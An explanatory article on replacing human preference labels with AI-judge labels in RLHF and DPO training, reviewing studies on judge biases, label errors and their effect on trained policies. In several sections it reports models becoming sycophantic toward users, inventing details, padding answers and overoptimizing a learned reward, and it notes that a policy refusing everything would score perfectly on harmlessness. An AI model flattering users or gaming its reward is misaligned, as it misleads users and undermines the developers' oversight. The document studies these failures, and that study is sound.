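# Replacing human preference labels with AI verdicts, and the biases that come with them

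## How an AI judge relabels preference data

Developers of chat assistants train their language models partly on comparisons. A person reads a preference pair, which is a prompt with two candidate answers, and marks the better answer. The developer then uses this human label to adjust the model so that answers like the better one become more likely. Many developers now prompt a second, strong language model, the judge, to pick the better answer, and they store its judge label in place of the human label. If they keep the prompts and answers and change only the labels, they are relabeling the data.

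Suppose a model trained on human labels pads its answers, flatters its users or invents facts, and retraining it on an AI judge's labels removes the fault. This improvement alone doesn't show that the raters had favoured the fault by mistake and the judge corrected them. To establish that, we also need to know how labels affect training and what else changes when an AI supplies them.

### From one label to a trained policy

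*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check a recent source. The human annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

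Zuma had left office in 2018, so the label went to the correct answer. But GPT-4's answer is also much longer, uses full sentences and includes a caution. The label is a single bit, so it doesn't record which of these qualities influenced the rater. A model trained on it could learn to favor any of them.

In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training runs in three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on written demonstrations, which gives a reference model. Next comes the reward model, usually a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that gives a single number. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ it returns a score $r(x,y)$. To get from verdicts to scores, developers mostly assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

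$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first to the second. The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

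$$L_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Only differences between scores count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting it becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Any feature the two answers share therefore drops out. If a feature regularly accompanies the chosen answer, it gets a positive weight whether or not the raters cared about it, unless some other feature accounts for the pattern better.

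In the last stage the developer trains the policy, the model that will eventually talk to users, to write answers that score well:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ gives each possible answer a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the answers the policy writes to them. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

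The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what the raters wanted. Past some point, higher scores go with worse answers, which is called overoptimization. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first model. Both models' scores rose at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. Lambert regards the problem as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model, and that includes a reward model trained on judge labels.

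Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high reward. The tilt can be steep: with $\beta = 0.5$, a lead of one point multiplies the odds of an answer over its rival by about 7, and with $\beta = 0.1$ by about 22,000. A slight leaning in the labels can become a strong habit in the policy.

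One can also read the equation backwards and express the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. That term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, with $\theta$ standing for the parameters in training:

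$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was under the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's. As Lambert notes, this can happen even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood drops more. The size of each update also depends on the pair. A pair that the policy already ranks as labelled contributes almost nothing, while a pair that it ranks the other way gets a weight close to one. So a few mistaken labels among many good ones keep affecting training, and more strongly than the rest.

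Whether or not training uses a reward model, the label only determines which answer is $y_c$ and which is $y_r$. In a flipped pair, the judge's label reverses the human one, so the two answers swap roles.

### Putting the judge in the rater's place

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2024 Google paper by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, compares human and AI labels, using PaLM 2 models in three sizes as judges. The prompt opens with a description of the task, sometimes followed by a few worked examples, then gives the text and the two answers, and ends with "Preferred Response=". The researchers take the probabilities the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them so that they sum to one.

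"RLAIF vs. RLHF" tests a short preamble, which essentially asks which answer is better, and a long one modeled on the instructions given to human raters. It also tests having the judge reason before giving a verdict, which takes two calls. The first asks the judge to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality and to explain which answer is better. The second repeats the prompt with that explanation added and asks for the verdict. With the short preamble, reasoning raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries of Reddit posts and from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpful dialogue. Adding eight worked examples to the long preamble lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

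Lee and colleagues also used agreement with human labels to pick the prompt for each task. This is a sensible way to build a cheap substitute for raters, but a judge tuned to reproduce human verdicts is poorly suited to showing that those verdicts are wrong. For summaries, they kept only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, so we can infer little about doubtful cases from the roughly 77% agreement.

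An AI judge's verdict depends partly on the order of the answers. To measure this position bias, Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. A judge that goes by content would pick the same answer both times. Instead, the largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always picked the first position, while the two smaller ones nearly always picked the second. The remedy is to run both orders and average the results.

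Take the South African pair, with invented numbers. If the judge gives GPT-4's answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the average is 0.7. The developer can keep that figure as a soft label, or round it to a hard label that just names the winner. With a soft label $p$ for the first answer, and $\Delta$ for its lead in score over the second, the reward model's loss becomes

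$$L_{\mathrm{soft}} = -\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

and is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. For $p = 0.7$ that is a lead of about 0.85 points, and pushing the scores further apart makes the loss worse. A hard label sets $p$ to 1, and then the loss has no lowest point. Every increase in the lead reduces it, and only the other pairs and the end of training hold the scores back.

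Lee and colleagues used soft labels, whereas human labels are mostly hard. Lambert writes that even when raters give graded scores, the most common practice is to reduce them to chosen and rejected. A developer who replaces hard human labels with soft judge labels therefore changes both who decides and how strongly each decision counts. If a fault then disappears, the switch to soft labels may be part of the reason.

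### Fixed pairs, new pairs and direct scores

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) refers to several uses of an AI judge, which have very different implications for rater error.

Strict relabeling keeps the same response pairs and replaces only their labels. For example, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on a dataset's human labels and another on an AI judge's labels for the same dataset. The two setups were not perfectly matched, because for summaries the reward models started from different checkpoints.

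*Clean a Preference Dataset with JudgeLMTask and GPT4-turbo*, a tutorial from the labeling-software maker Argilla, has GPT-4-turbo score both answers in each of 12,859 pairs. The preference reversed in about 2,000 pairs, and about 4,000 became ties. The original labels came from an assumption that the answer by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-turbo was always better, so the reversals measure disagreement with that assumption rather than with human raters. The judge saw each pair in only one order, chosen at random. This keeps position bias from favouring one side across the dataset but doesn't remove it from individual verdicts.

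Argilla then dropped the ties, the pairs whose better answer scored below 8, and the pairs whose question came from the training set of a mathematics benchmark. That left 5,922 pairs, less than half of the original data. The company reports that a model trained on these pairs did better than the same model trained on the full original set. The new labels may explain some of the gain, but so may the filtering, and the tutorial gives no way to separate the two effects.

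A developer can also have other models, or the policy itself, write new answers for the judge to label. Most large judge-labelled datasets came about this way, but it removes the control that relabeling provides by keeping the answers fixed. If the old answers were often padded and the new ones seldom are, the policy may stop padding its answers whether a human or the judge labels the data, because few padded answers are left to choose.

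The third practice does away with pairs. In what Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 while the policy is training. The score is the average of the ten ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge gives to each:

$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

and the researchers rescale it to run from −1 to 1 and use it as the reward. Their motive was that a reward model goes stale: it has learned from answers by the initial policy, and as training proceeds the answers look less and less like those. A more recent variant, which Lambert describes, gives the judge a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for the particular prompt. Either way there are no stored verdicts to set beside human ones, and so no flipped pairs to examine. A policy trained like this may well be free of a fault that an older, human-labelled policy had, but the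 two differ in the source of the verdicts, the answers judged and the form of the reward, all at once.

Relabeling is the only method that keeps the answers the same, provided no pairs are dropped afterwards. Claims that human raters caused a fault are therefore much weaker when they are based on new pairs or direct scores.

### How judge labels spread

The practice goes back to Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, which also gave RLAIF its name. Anthropic's researchers wrote a set of principles, called the constitution. A model used these to criticise and revise its own answers, and the researchers fine-tuned on the results. To produce the preference data, a model received a prompt, two answers marked A and B and some of the principles, and chose the better answer. With the models of the time, one could compare the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". According to *A Comprehensive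 Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the model provided the labels for harmlessness, people provided those for helpfulness, and a single reward model learned from both. Lee and colleagues add that the work did not directly compare human with AI feedback. It therefore cannot show that human raters had been judging harmlessness wrongly.

DPO appeared in May 2023 and made preference training affordable for small groups, who then needed data. UltraFeedback supplied it by having a pool of models answer a large collection of prompts and GPT-4 score the answers. Lambert calls it the first dataset of its kind for DPO-type training. Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, used an expanded version of the method and mixed in answers from the model being trained. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, used chosen answers from a large Qwen model and rejected answers from a very small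 one. This labels answers by which model wrote them instead of by a verdict, which is close to the assumption Argilla had set out to remove.

Lambert, writing in September 2026, says that most of the popular datasets for DPO-type training use labels from a frontier model. This is his informed estimate for public datasets, and he gives no count. Zhong and colleagues were more cautious in 2025, writing that AI preferences had the potential to become an alternative to human ones. Much of the shift is due to price. By Lambert's figures, a human preference costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a judge's costs less than a cent. Human labels are still in use, and NVIDIA mixes them with model feedback. Much less is on record about what companies do internally, but many people there still see human data as a major advantage over competitors.

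Lambert also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. He gives no measurement to support this, and "low bias" seems generous if raters really do reward padding and flattery. Still, if the rule is even roughly right, relabeling removes a good deal of random disagreement and adds the judge's own systematic biases at the same time. Either change could make a fault disappear even if no rater had made a mistake.

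## The inference from a vanished failure to a human error

The argument that blames the raters for a failure which disappears after relabeling has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A policy trained on human labels shows a failure.
2. A second policy went through the same training, except that judge labels replaced the human labels.
3. The second policy does not show the failure, by a measure that does not depend on the judge.
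4. The only difference between the two label sets that matters for this failure is that the judge's set is free of certain errors by the raters.
5. Therefore those errors caused the failure.

An error here is a label that the rater would withdraw after checking the facts or applying the instructions carefully. If the rater checks and stands by the label, it is a preference, even if it seems odd to the developer.

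Each premise could be wrong. The failure may have existed before preference training, in which case the human labels merely didn't remove it, or a poor training setting may cause it whatever the labels. Other things may have changed along with the source of the labels, such as the answers, the number of pairs, the type of label (hard or soft), or the checkpoint the reward model started from. The failure may only seem to be gone because the AI judge graded the answers, or because someone looked at too few of them.

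Even if none of this applies, the experiment shows only that changing the labels removed the failure, not that anything was wrong with the old ones. To conclude that, we would have to assume that the two sets differ only in the raters' errors. No training run can confirm this assumption, because training uses the verdicts and not the reasons behind them. The judge's labels may instead be less noisy, which was enough to make overoptimization disappear in AlpacaFarm, a simulator of human feedback. Or they may reflect a different taste, or the judge's own biases toward certain lengths, certain styles and text like its own.

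In another invented example, human raters and an AI judge label the same 100 pairs of answers, each with one padded answer and one unpadded. The raters choose the padded answer in 60 pairs and the judge in 40. A policy trained on the judge's labels will probably pad less than one trained on the raters' labels. But the difference in labels could arise because the raters skimmed, because they read closely and wanted the extra detail, or because the judge is biased towards short answers. The labels would be the same in all three cases, and so would the policies.

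### Google's comparison of human and AI labels

The 2023 experiments by Lee and colleagues are a good test of the argument because people graded the results. The policies and reward models were small PaLM 2 models, and the judge was the largest PaLM 2 model. The response pairs came from OpenAI's 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and from two Anthropic sets of over 40,000 dialogues each, one labeled for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For summaries and helpful dialogue, evaluators ranked the policies' answers to the same input from best to worst, without ties. The baseline is the model before preference training. Win rates corrected for length are in brackets.

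| Win rate according to human evaluators | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

The correction matters because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, against 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. They call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression captures how length affects the evaluators. If the extra length is a fault, replacing human labels with AI labels did not remove it.

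On these two tasks, human labels and the judge's labels led to equally good policies, as far as the evaluators could tell. This counts against the view that human labels are full of harmful errors that a judge avoids. With the prompts that Lee and colleagues used for training, the judge agreed with the human label on 78% of the sampled summary pairs, 69% of the helpfulness pairs and 72% of the harmlessness pairs, so it reversed between a fifth and a third of the labels. If most of these reversals had been corrections that mattered, the policy trained on the judge's labels should have done better. But the judge may have corrected many labels and spoiled about as many others.

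Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with an earlier estimate that people agree with each other on 73–77% of summary pairs. The comparison probably makes the judge look better than it is, because its figure leaves out the doubtful pairs. An agreement rate also does not show which of two raters is right when they differ.

The smallest PaLM 2 model was a much weaker judge. It agreed with the raters on only 62.7% of summary pairs and usually chose by position. Yet evaluators preferred the policy trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% for the policy trained on the large judge's labels. The small model is unlikely to have been correcting the raters' errors, so a policy's success is poor evidence that its judge was accurate.

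The reward models complicate matters further. Lee and colleagues checked how often each one gave the higher score to the answer a rater had chosen, on pairs held out from training:

| Accuracy on held-out human labels | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.7% | 72.1% |

The reward models trained on human labels were more accurate, as expected when training and test labels come from the same source, but they did not produce better policies. In one case, the less accurate of two reward models produced the policy that evaluators preferred. A model trained on labels from the judge's short prompt matched 77.9% of the held-out human labels, while one trained on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning matched 74.2%. Evaluators preferred the summaries from the second model's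 policy 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length.

A reward model can do worse on the held-out human-labeled pairs and still give useful scores to the new answers that a policy writes during training. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that any particular human label is wrong.

### Invented facts in summaries

Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details in its summaries when the policy trained on AI labels did not, so AI labels appear to fix the problem. In summarizing a post about anxiety and a suspected heart problem, the human-label policy said the author was 20 years old, which has no basis in the post. The AI-label policy didn't mention an age.

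The researchers noticed this while reading summaries and did not count how often it happened. They also found that the AI-label policy wrote more run-on sentences, and that several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" although the posts contained no such question. They list the added question as a wording problem, but it is arguably a fabrication too.

They then had people rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which policy had written which. The scores did not differ significantly, but 70 pairs are only enough to detect a large gap. If every pair had a winner, one policy would have to win about 44 of them to pass the usual test of significance, so a modest difference in how much the policies invented could easily have been missed. Still, the evidence so far does not show that the human-label policy invented more, which leaves no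 established difference to attribute to rater errors.

Even if a larger test confirmed the difference, the labels might not be the cause. For summaries, the reward model for AI labels started from a model already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, while the one for human labels started from plain PaLM 2. Lee and colleagues chose plain PaLM 2 because it gave the human-label model slightly higher accuracy on held-out human labels, 79.3% against 78.7%. That small gap doesn't show that the choice was harmless, because accuracy was a poor guide to quality in the comparison of prompts. A reward model that started as a summarizer of Reddit posts might give lower scores to claims missing from the posts, whether its labels came from humans or an AI.

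Lee and colleagues also used a language model to help choose the final policies. They took four checkpoints with high rewards from each training run, had an off-the-shelf language model compare their answers with the baseline's, looked at a dozen examples themselves and kept the checkpoint that did best overall. They used this procedure for both kinds of labels, so it doesn't clearly favor either. But if the selecting model's preferences were similar to the judge's, the selection may have excluded the human-label checkpoints that differed most from the AI-label policy. The two final policies would then look more alike than the labels alone would have made them.

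### The gain in harmlessness

The harmlessness result is much stronger. Many answers were equally safe and hard to rank, so evaluators marked each one separately as harmless or harmful. They judged 64% of the baseline's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 88% for the one trained on AI labels. The lead of the AI-label policy over the human-label policy is statistically significant and remains after correction for length, which gives 64%, 78% and 91%. Here both reward models started from the same checkpoint, and people did the final grading. The judge's labels were still soft and the human ones hard, and a language model still helped to pick the checkpoints. With those reservations, it is reasonable to accept that the change of labels made the policy safer.

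Harmful answers made up 36% of the total before preference training, 24% after training on human labels and 12% after training on AI labels. Training on human labels cut the share by a third and training on AI labels cut it by two thirds, so the human labels didn't cause the harmful answers. At most, the raters' errors kept the human labels from reducing the share further.

Errors are a plausible explanation. A rater in a hurry may miss that a polite answer contains workable instructions for a crime. But noise could have the same effect. Suppose raters pick the safer answer in 60% of pairs and miss it in the rest through inattention, while the judge picks it in 90%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the safer answer then leads by 0.4 points in the reward model trained on human labels and by 2.2 points in the one trained on the judge's labels. The human labels favor safety on balance, but they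 reward the policy much less for it.

The judge may also have applied a stricter standard. It had to decide only which response was the most harmful, and its prompt included two worked examples, one about embezzlement and one about ransomware. In both, the harmful response was the one that gave practical advice for committing the crime. Raters who had not seen these examples may have had a different threshold for harm, or given an answer credit for being informative. If they would stand by such labels, the labels reflect their preferences and are not errors.

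We also don't know how much helpfulness, if any, was lost in making the answers safer, because Lee and colleagues give no helpfulness ratings for the harmlessness policies. A policy that refuses every request would score 100% on this measure. The evaluators judged the answers safer, but we can't infer from that why the original raters labeled the training pairs as they did.

### The same labels under DPO and IPO

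If human errors make a policy worse, correcting them should help under any reasonable training method. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, tried two. Their 5,240 conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, and each pair had both a visitor's label and one from GPT-4-Turbo. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with DPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant meant to prevent overfitting. Let $h$ be the chosen answer's log ratio minus the rejected one's, so that the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. The IPO loss is instead

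$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. The IPO loss is lowest at a fixed value of $h$ and rises beyond it, so training on a label can't widen the gap between the two answers without limit.

GPT-4 scored the trained models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Before preference training, Zephyr-7B scored 6.753.

| MT-Bench score | GPT-4-Turbo labels | Human labels |
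|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.994 | 6.722 |
| IPO | 5.125 | 5.484 |
| DPO, half of the labels reversed | 7.081 | 6.703 |
| DPO, tuned $\beta$ | not run | 7.184 |

The model trained on the judge's labels scored higher under DPO, and the one trained on human labels scored higher under IPO, although both IPO models scored far below their starting point. Devanathan and colleagues worried that GPT-4 might favor a model trained on labels from the closely related GPT-4-Turbo, so they had three annotators compare the two DPO models blind on 160 outputs. By majority vote, the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo labels won 63 comparisons, the one trained on human labels won 46, and 51 were ties. This result agrees with GPT-4's scores, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight.

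A fabricated detail also seems to disappear in another example. The prompt describes a red house, a greenhouse and a pink place, and asks where the White House is. The model trained on human labels answered that it was behind the red house and the greenhouse, and was the residence of the President of the United States. The model trained on GPT-4-Turbo labels answered that the description doesn't mention it. Devanathan and colleagues suggest that biases in human preferences or inconsistent annotation may be responsible, but say this needs further study.

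Some of their other results make this inference doubtful. They retrained on the same human labels, mistakes included, with different values of $\beta$, and the best score rose to 7.184, above that of the model trained on GPT-4-Turbo labels. Part of the gain may come from trying eleven values and keeping the best, and they did not do the same for the GPT-4-Turbo labels, so we can't say which set of labels is better. But changing $\beta$ more than closed the gap that one might have blamed on the raters.

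The test with reversed labels gave a stranger result, as the gap between the two sets' models grew from 0.27 to 0.38 points. Reversing a random half of the labels turns them all into coin tosses, whoever gave them, so the two sets should produce equally good models. Devanathan and colleagues do not say how they chose the labels to reverse, but if they chose at random, the gap cannot depend on which labels were right. Variation between runs may explain it, although each score is an average over four runs. The small dataset probably matters as well, since on the much larger UltraFeedback set, reversing half of the labels lowered the score from 7.225 to 6.403.

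### Reversing, deleting and imitating labels

If most flipped pairs are rater errors, reversing their labels should be better than deleting the pairs, because a corrected label still carries information. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared the two treatments. GPT-4o scored both answers in each pair and marked the label as unreliable when the rejected answer scored higher. The researchers then trained Llama3-8B with DPO, and a separate reward model graded its answers:

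| Average reward | Labels unchanged | Marked labels reversed | Marked pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 6.001 | 5.766 | 6.113 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 6.318 | 5.745 | 6.928 |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 6.509 | 5.300 | 5.657 |

Reversing labels did worse than deleting them on all three datasets, and worse than leaving them alone. On the Anthropic dialogues, GPT-4o itself judged that the model trained on reversed labels won or tied against the original 57% of the time. Because that figure includes ties, there may have been more losses than wins.

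Yeh and Li point out that reversing a label only helps if the rater chose the worse answer. When both answers are harmful, or the prompt is too vague for either to be good, there is no right label to restore. They examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that a vote of six reward models had marked as unreliable. Many had vague prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without product data, and some of the marked labels were correct.

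The same vote gives the error explanation its best support in these experiments. On the Anthropic dialogues, reversing the labels that a majority of the six models rejected raised the average reward from 6.001 to 7.010. Real mislabeling would explain this, but the grader was also a reward model and may have favored the same kinds of answers as the six models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing labels in the same way lowered the average reward from 6.318 to 3.179. Yeh and Li also fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers before DPO, so a reversed label changed which answer the model learned to imitate as well as which it learned to prefer.

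In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made the opposite assumption. They had a language model label the Anthropic dialogues and Reddit summaries, and treated its departures from the human labels as mistakes. They used a reward model trained on the AI labels to help find the likely mistakes, then replaced those labels with human ones. They report that 6–7% of the usual human effort produced labels about as accurate as full human annotation, and that policies trained with their method did better than policies trained entirely on human labels. This suggests that some human labels did more harm than good, but the method also selects which pairs to trust, which may explain part of the gain. The same flipped pair from the Anthropic data would count as a human mistake for Yeh and Li and as a machine mistake for Xu and colleagues, although no one has checked which it was.

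The most recent comparison uses labels that were never meant to improve on the raters' own. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a linear probe on 500 human labels from the Anthropic dialogues. The probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, then labeled up to 50,000 pairs. Its labels matched the original ones on only 57–62% of those pairs, while human raters agree with each other on about 63%. Because the probe was trained on the raters' labels, it had no separate standard for correcting their shared misjudgments, though it may have smoothed out some of their inconsistency.

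Under DPO, the original labels beat the probe's in all five models that Galatolo and Beloucif trained. Under IPO, the probe's labels won more comparisons than they lost in three of the five. This reverses the 2024 result, where machine labels did better under DPO and human labels did better under IPO. A language model did most of the grading, but four human annotators found the same pattern on 250 pairs of responses. Random labels also beat the probe's under IPO in two of the five models, so a win under IPO is weak evidence of better labels.

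The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, sometimes produced degenerate text. Under IPO, this happened more often with the original human labels than with the probe's, so a developer who had tried only IPO would have seen fewer failures after relabeling and might have blamed the raters. Under DPO, the same model produced degenerate text more often with the probe's labels than with the human ones.

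## Rater errors and rater preferences

When an AI judge reverses a human label, deciding which of them was wrong requires a standard that doesn't come from either. Depending on the standard, the human label is an error if the rater chose it because they mistook a false claim for a true one, if it goes against what the developer asked raters to look for, or if the rater would withdraw it after careful checking. These standards often agree, but when they don't, the same label can be an error by one standard and a preference by another.

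### A missed date and a short answer

Suppose a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. One answer describes the events of the night in a confident paragraph but dates them to 9 November 1988. The other gives only the correct date, 9 November 1989. The rater picks the paragraph, and the judge reverses the label. The rater made a factual error and would surely withdraw the label on learning the right year, since the user only wanted the date.

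A rater may prefer an excellent outline for an essay on the end of the Cold War, even though it gets one year wrong, to a thin outline without mistakes. The rater may look up the date, agree that it is wrong and still keep the label, because one year is easy to fix. A label is a verdict on the whole answer, so a false statement in the chosen answer doesn't make the label an error. But if the instructions put accuracy before everything else, keeping the label violates them.

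Raters miss false statements, especially confident ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden prompts to make language models answer in a cautious or an authoritative tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples of each error type. The crowdworkers underreported factual errors and places where an answer misstated the user's text, more so in authoritative answers and less so in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

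This comparison involves no model verdicts, so if the researchers' own checks were right, the raters got the facts wrong. It is less clear how many preference labels these errors would reverse. A separate group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals to answer lowered these scores most, and factual errors lowered them much less. These crowdworkers may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not minded much, which their instructions allowed. Assertiveness and quality scores were correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may simply seem more assertive.

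When a rater prefers a shorter or longer answer, there may be no fact that settles whether the choice was an error. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Anthropic dialogues. A user whose friend has lost a family member asks how best to organize a funeral service. The rater chose a one-sentence answer recommending a funeral provider over a longer one that suggested finding out whether the friend had already picked a church or funeral home, and offering help instead of making the decisions. Yeh and colleagues list this label as a human mistake because the longer answer shows more respect for the friend and the family.

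Neither answer is false, and the instructions for this dataset deliberately left "helpful" undefined. A rater who wanted a direct answer could reread both and keep the label, which would make it a preference. If the instructions had asked for the answer that best fits the user's situation, the same label would be an error.

### A flattering answer

Suppose a user presents a faulty argument and mentions being proud of it. One answer praises the argument, the other points out the flaw, and the rater picks the praise. If the rater missed the flaw, the choice rests on a factual error. But the raters of the Anthropic dialogues had to choose as if they had written the request themselves, and someone playing a proud author may find praise more helpful. On reflection, some raters would change their label, and others would say that the encouragement mattered more.

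Researchers call a model's tendency to please the user sycophancy. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, names unreliable annotators as a major reason why reward models put too much weight on length and on agreement with the user, citing gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases. That explanation fits raters who miss a flaw, but not those who see it and still prefer the praise.

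Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for sycophantic answers in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the Anthropic dialogues. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then weighted the features to predict which answer the human rater preferred.

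The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out labels correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

The agreement feature doesn't record whether the user was right, so part of its weight may come from answers that rightly agreed. Sharma and colleagues therefore also had people and reward models choose between well-written answers that confirm a user's mistaken belief and answers that correct it. Both tended to prefer the correction, but not reliably. One reward model used in training Claude 2 became less sycophantic when the dialogue it was given included an explicit request from the user for the truth. It also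 picked more truthful answers when used to choose the best of several. Its parameters hadn't changed, so some of its preference for agreement came from how it interpreted what the user wanted, not from a lack of knowledge.

A newer study separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model decide whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

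| Gap in percentage points | Anthropic dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs with a claim | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment contains comparisons by annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement concerns claims that deserved agreement. Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask the questions themselves, is the large exception. A visitor who describes a quarrel and votes for the answer that takes their side might well stand by that vote.

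These figures depend on the grading model's judgments of validity. Those judgments matched the majority of human graders on 275 of 299 test items, and the gaps were also positive in all three datasets with each of two other grading models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, it may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general. Sycophancy could then develop even if raters make no errors.

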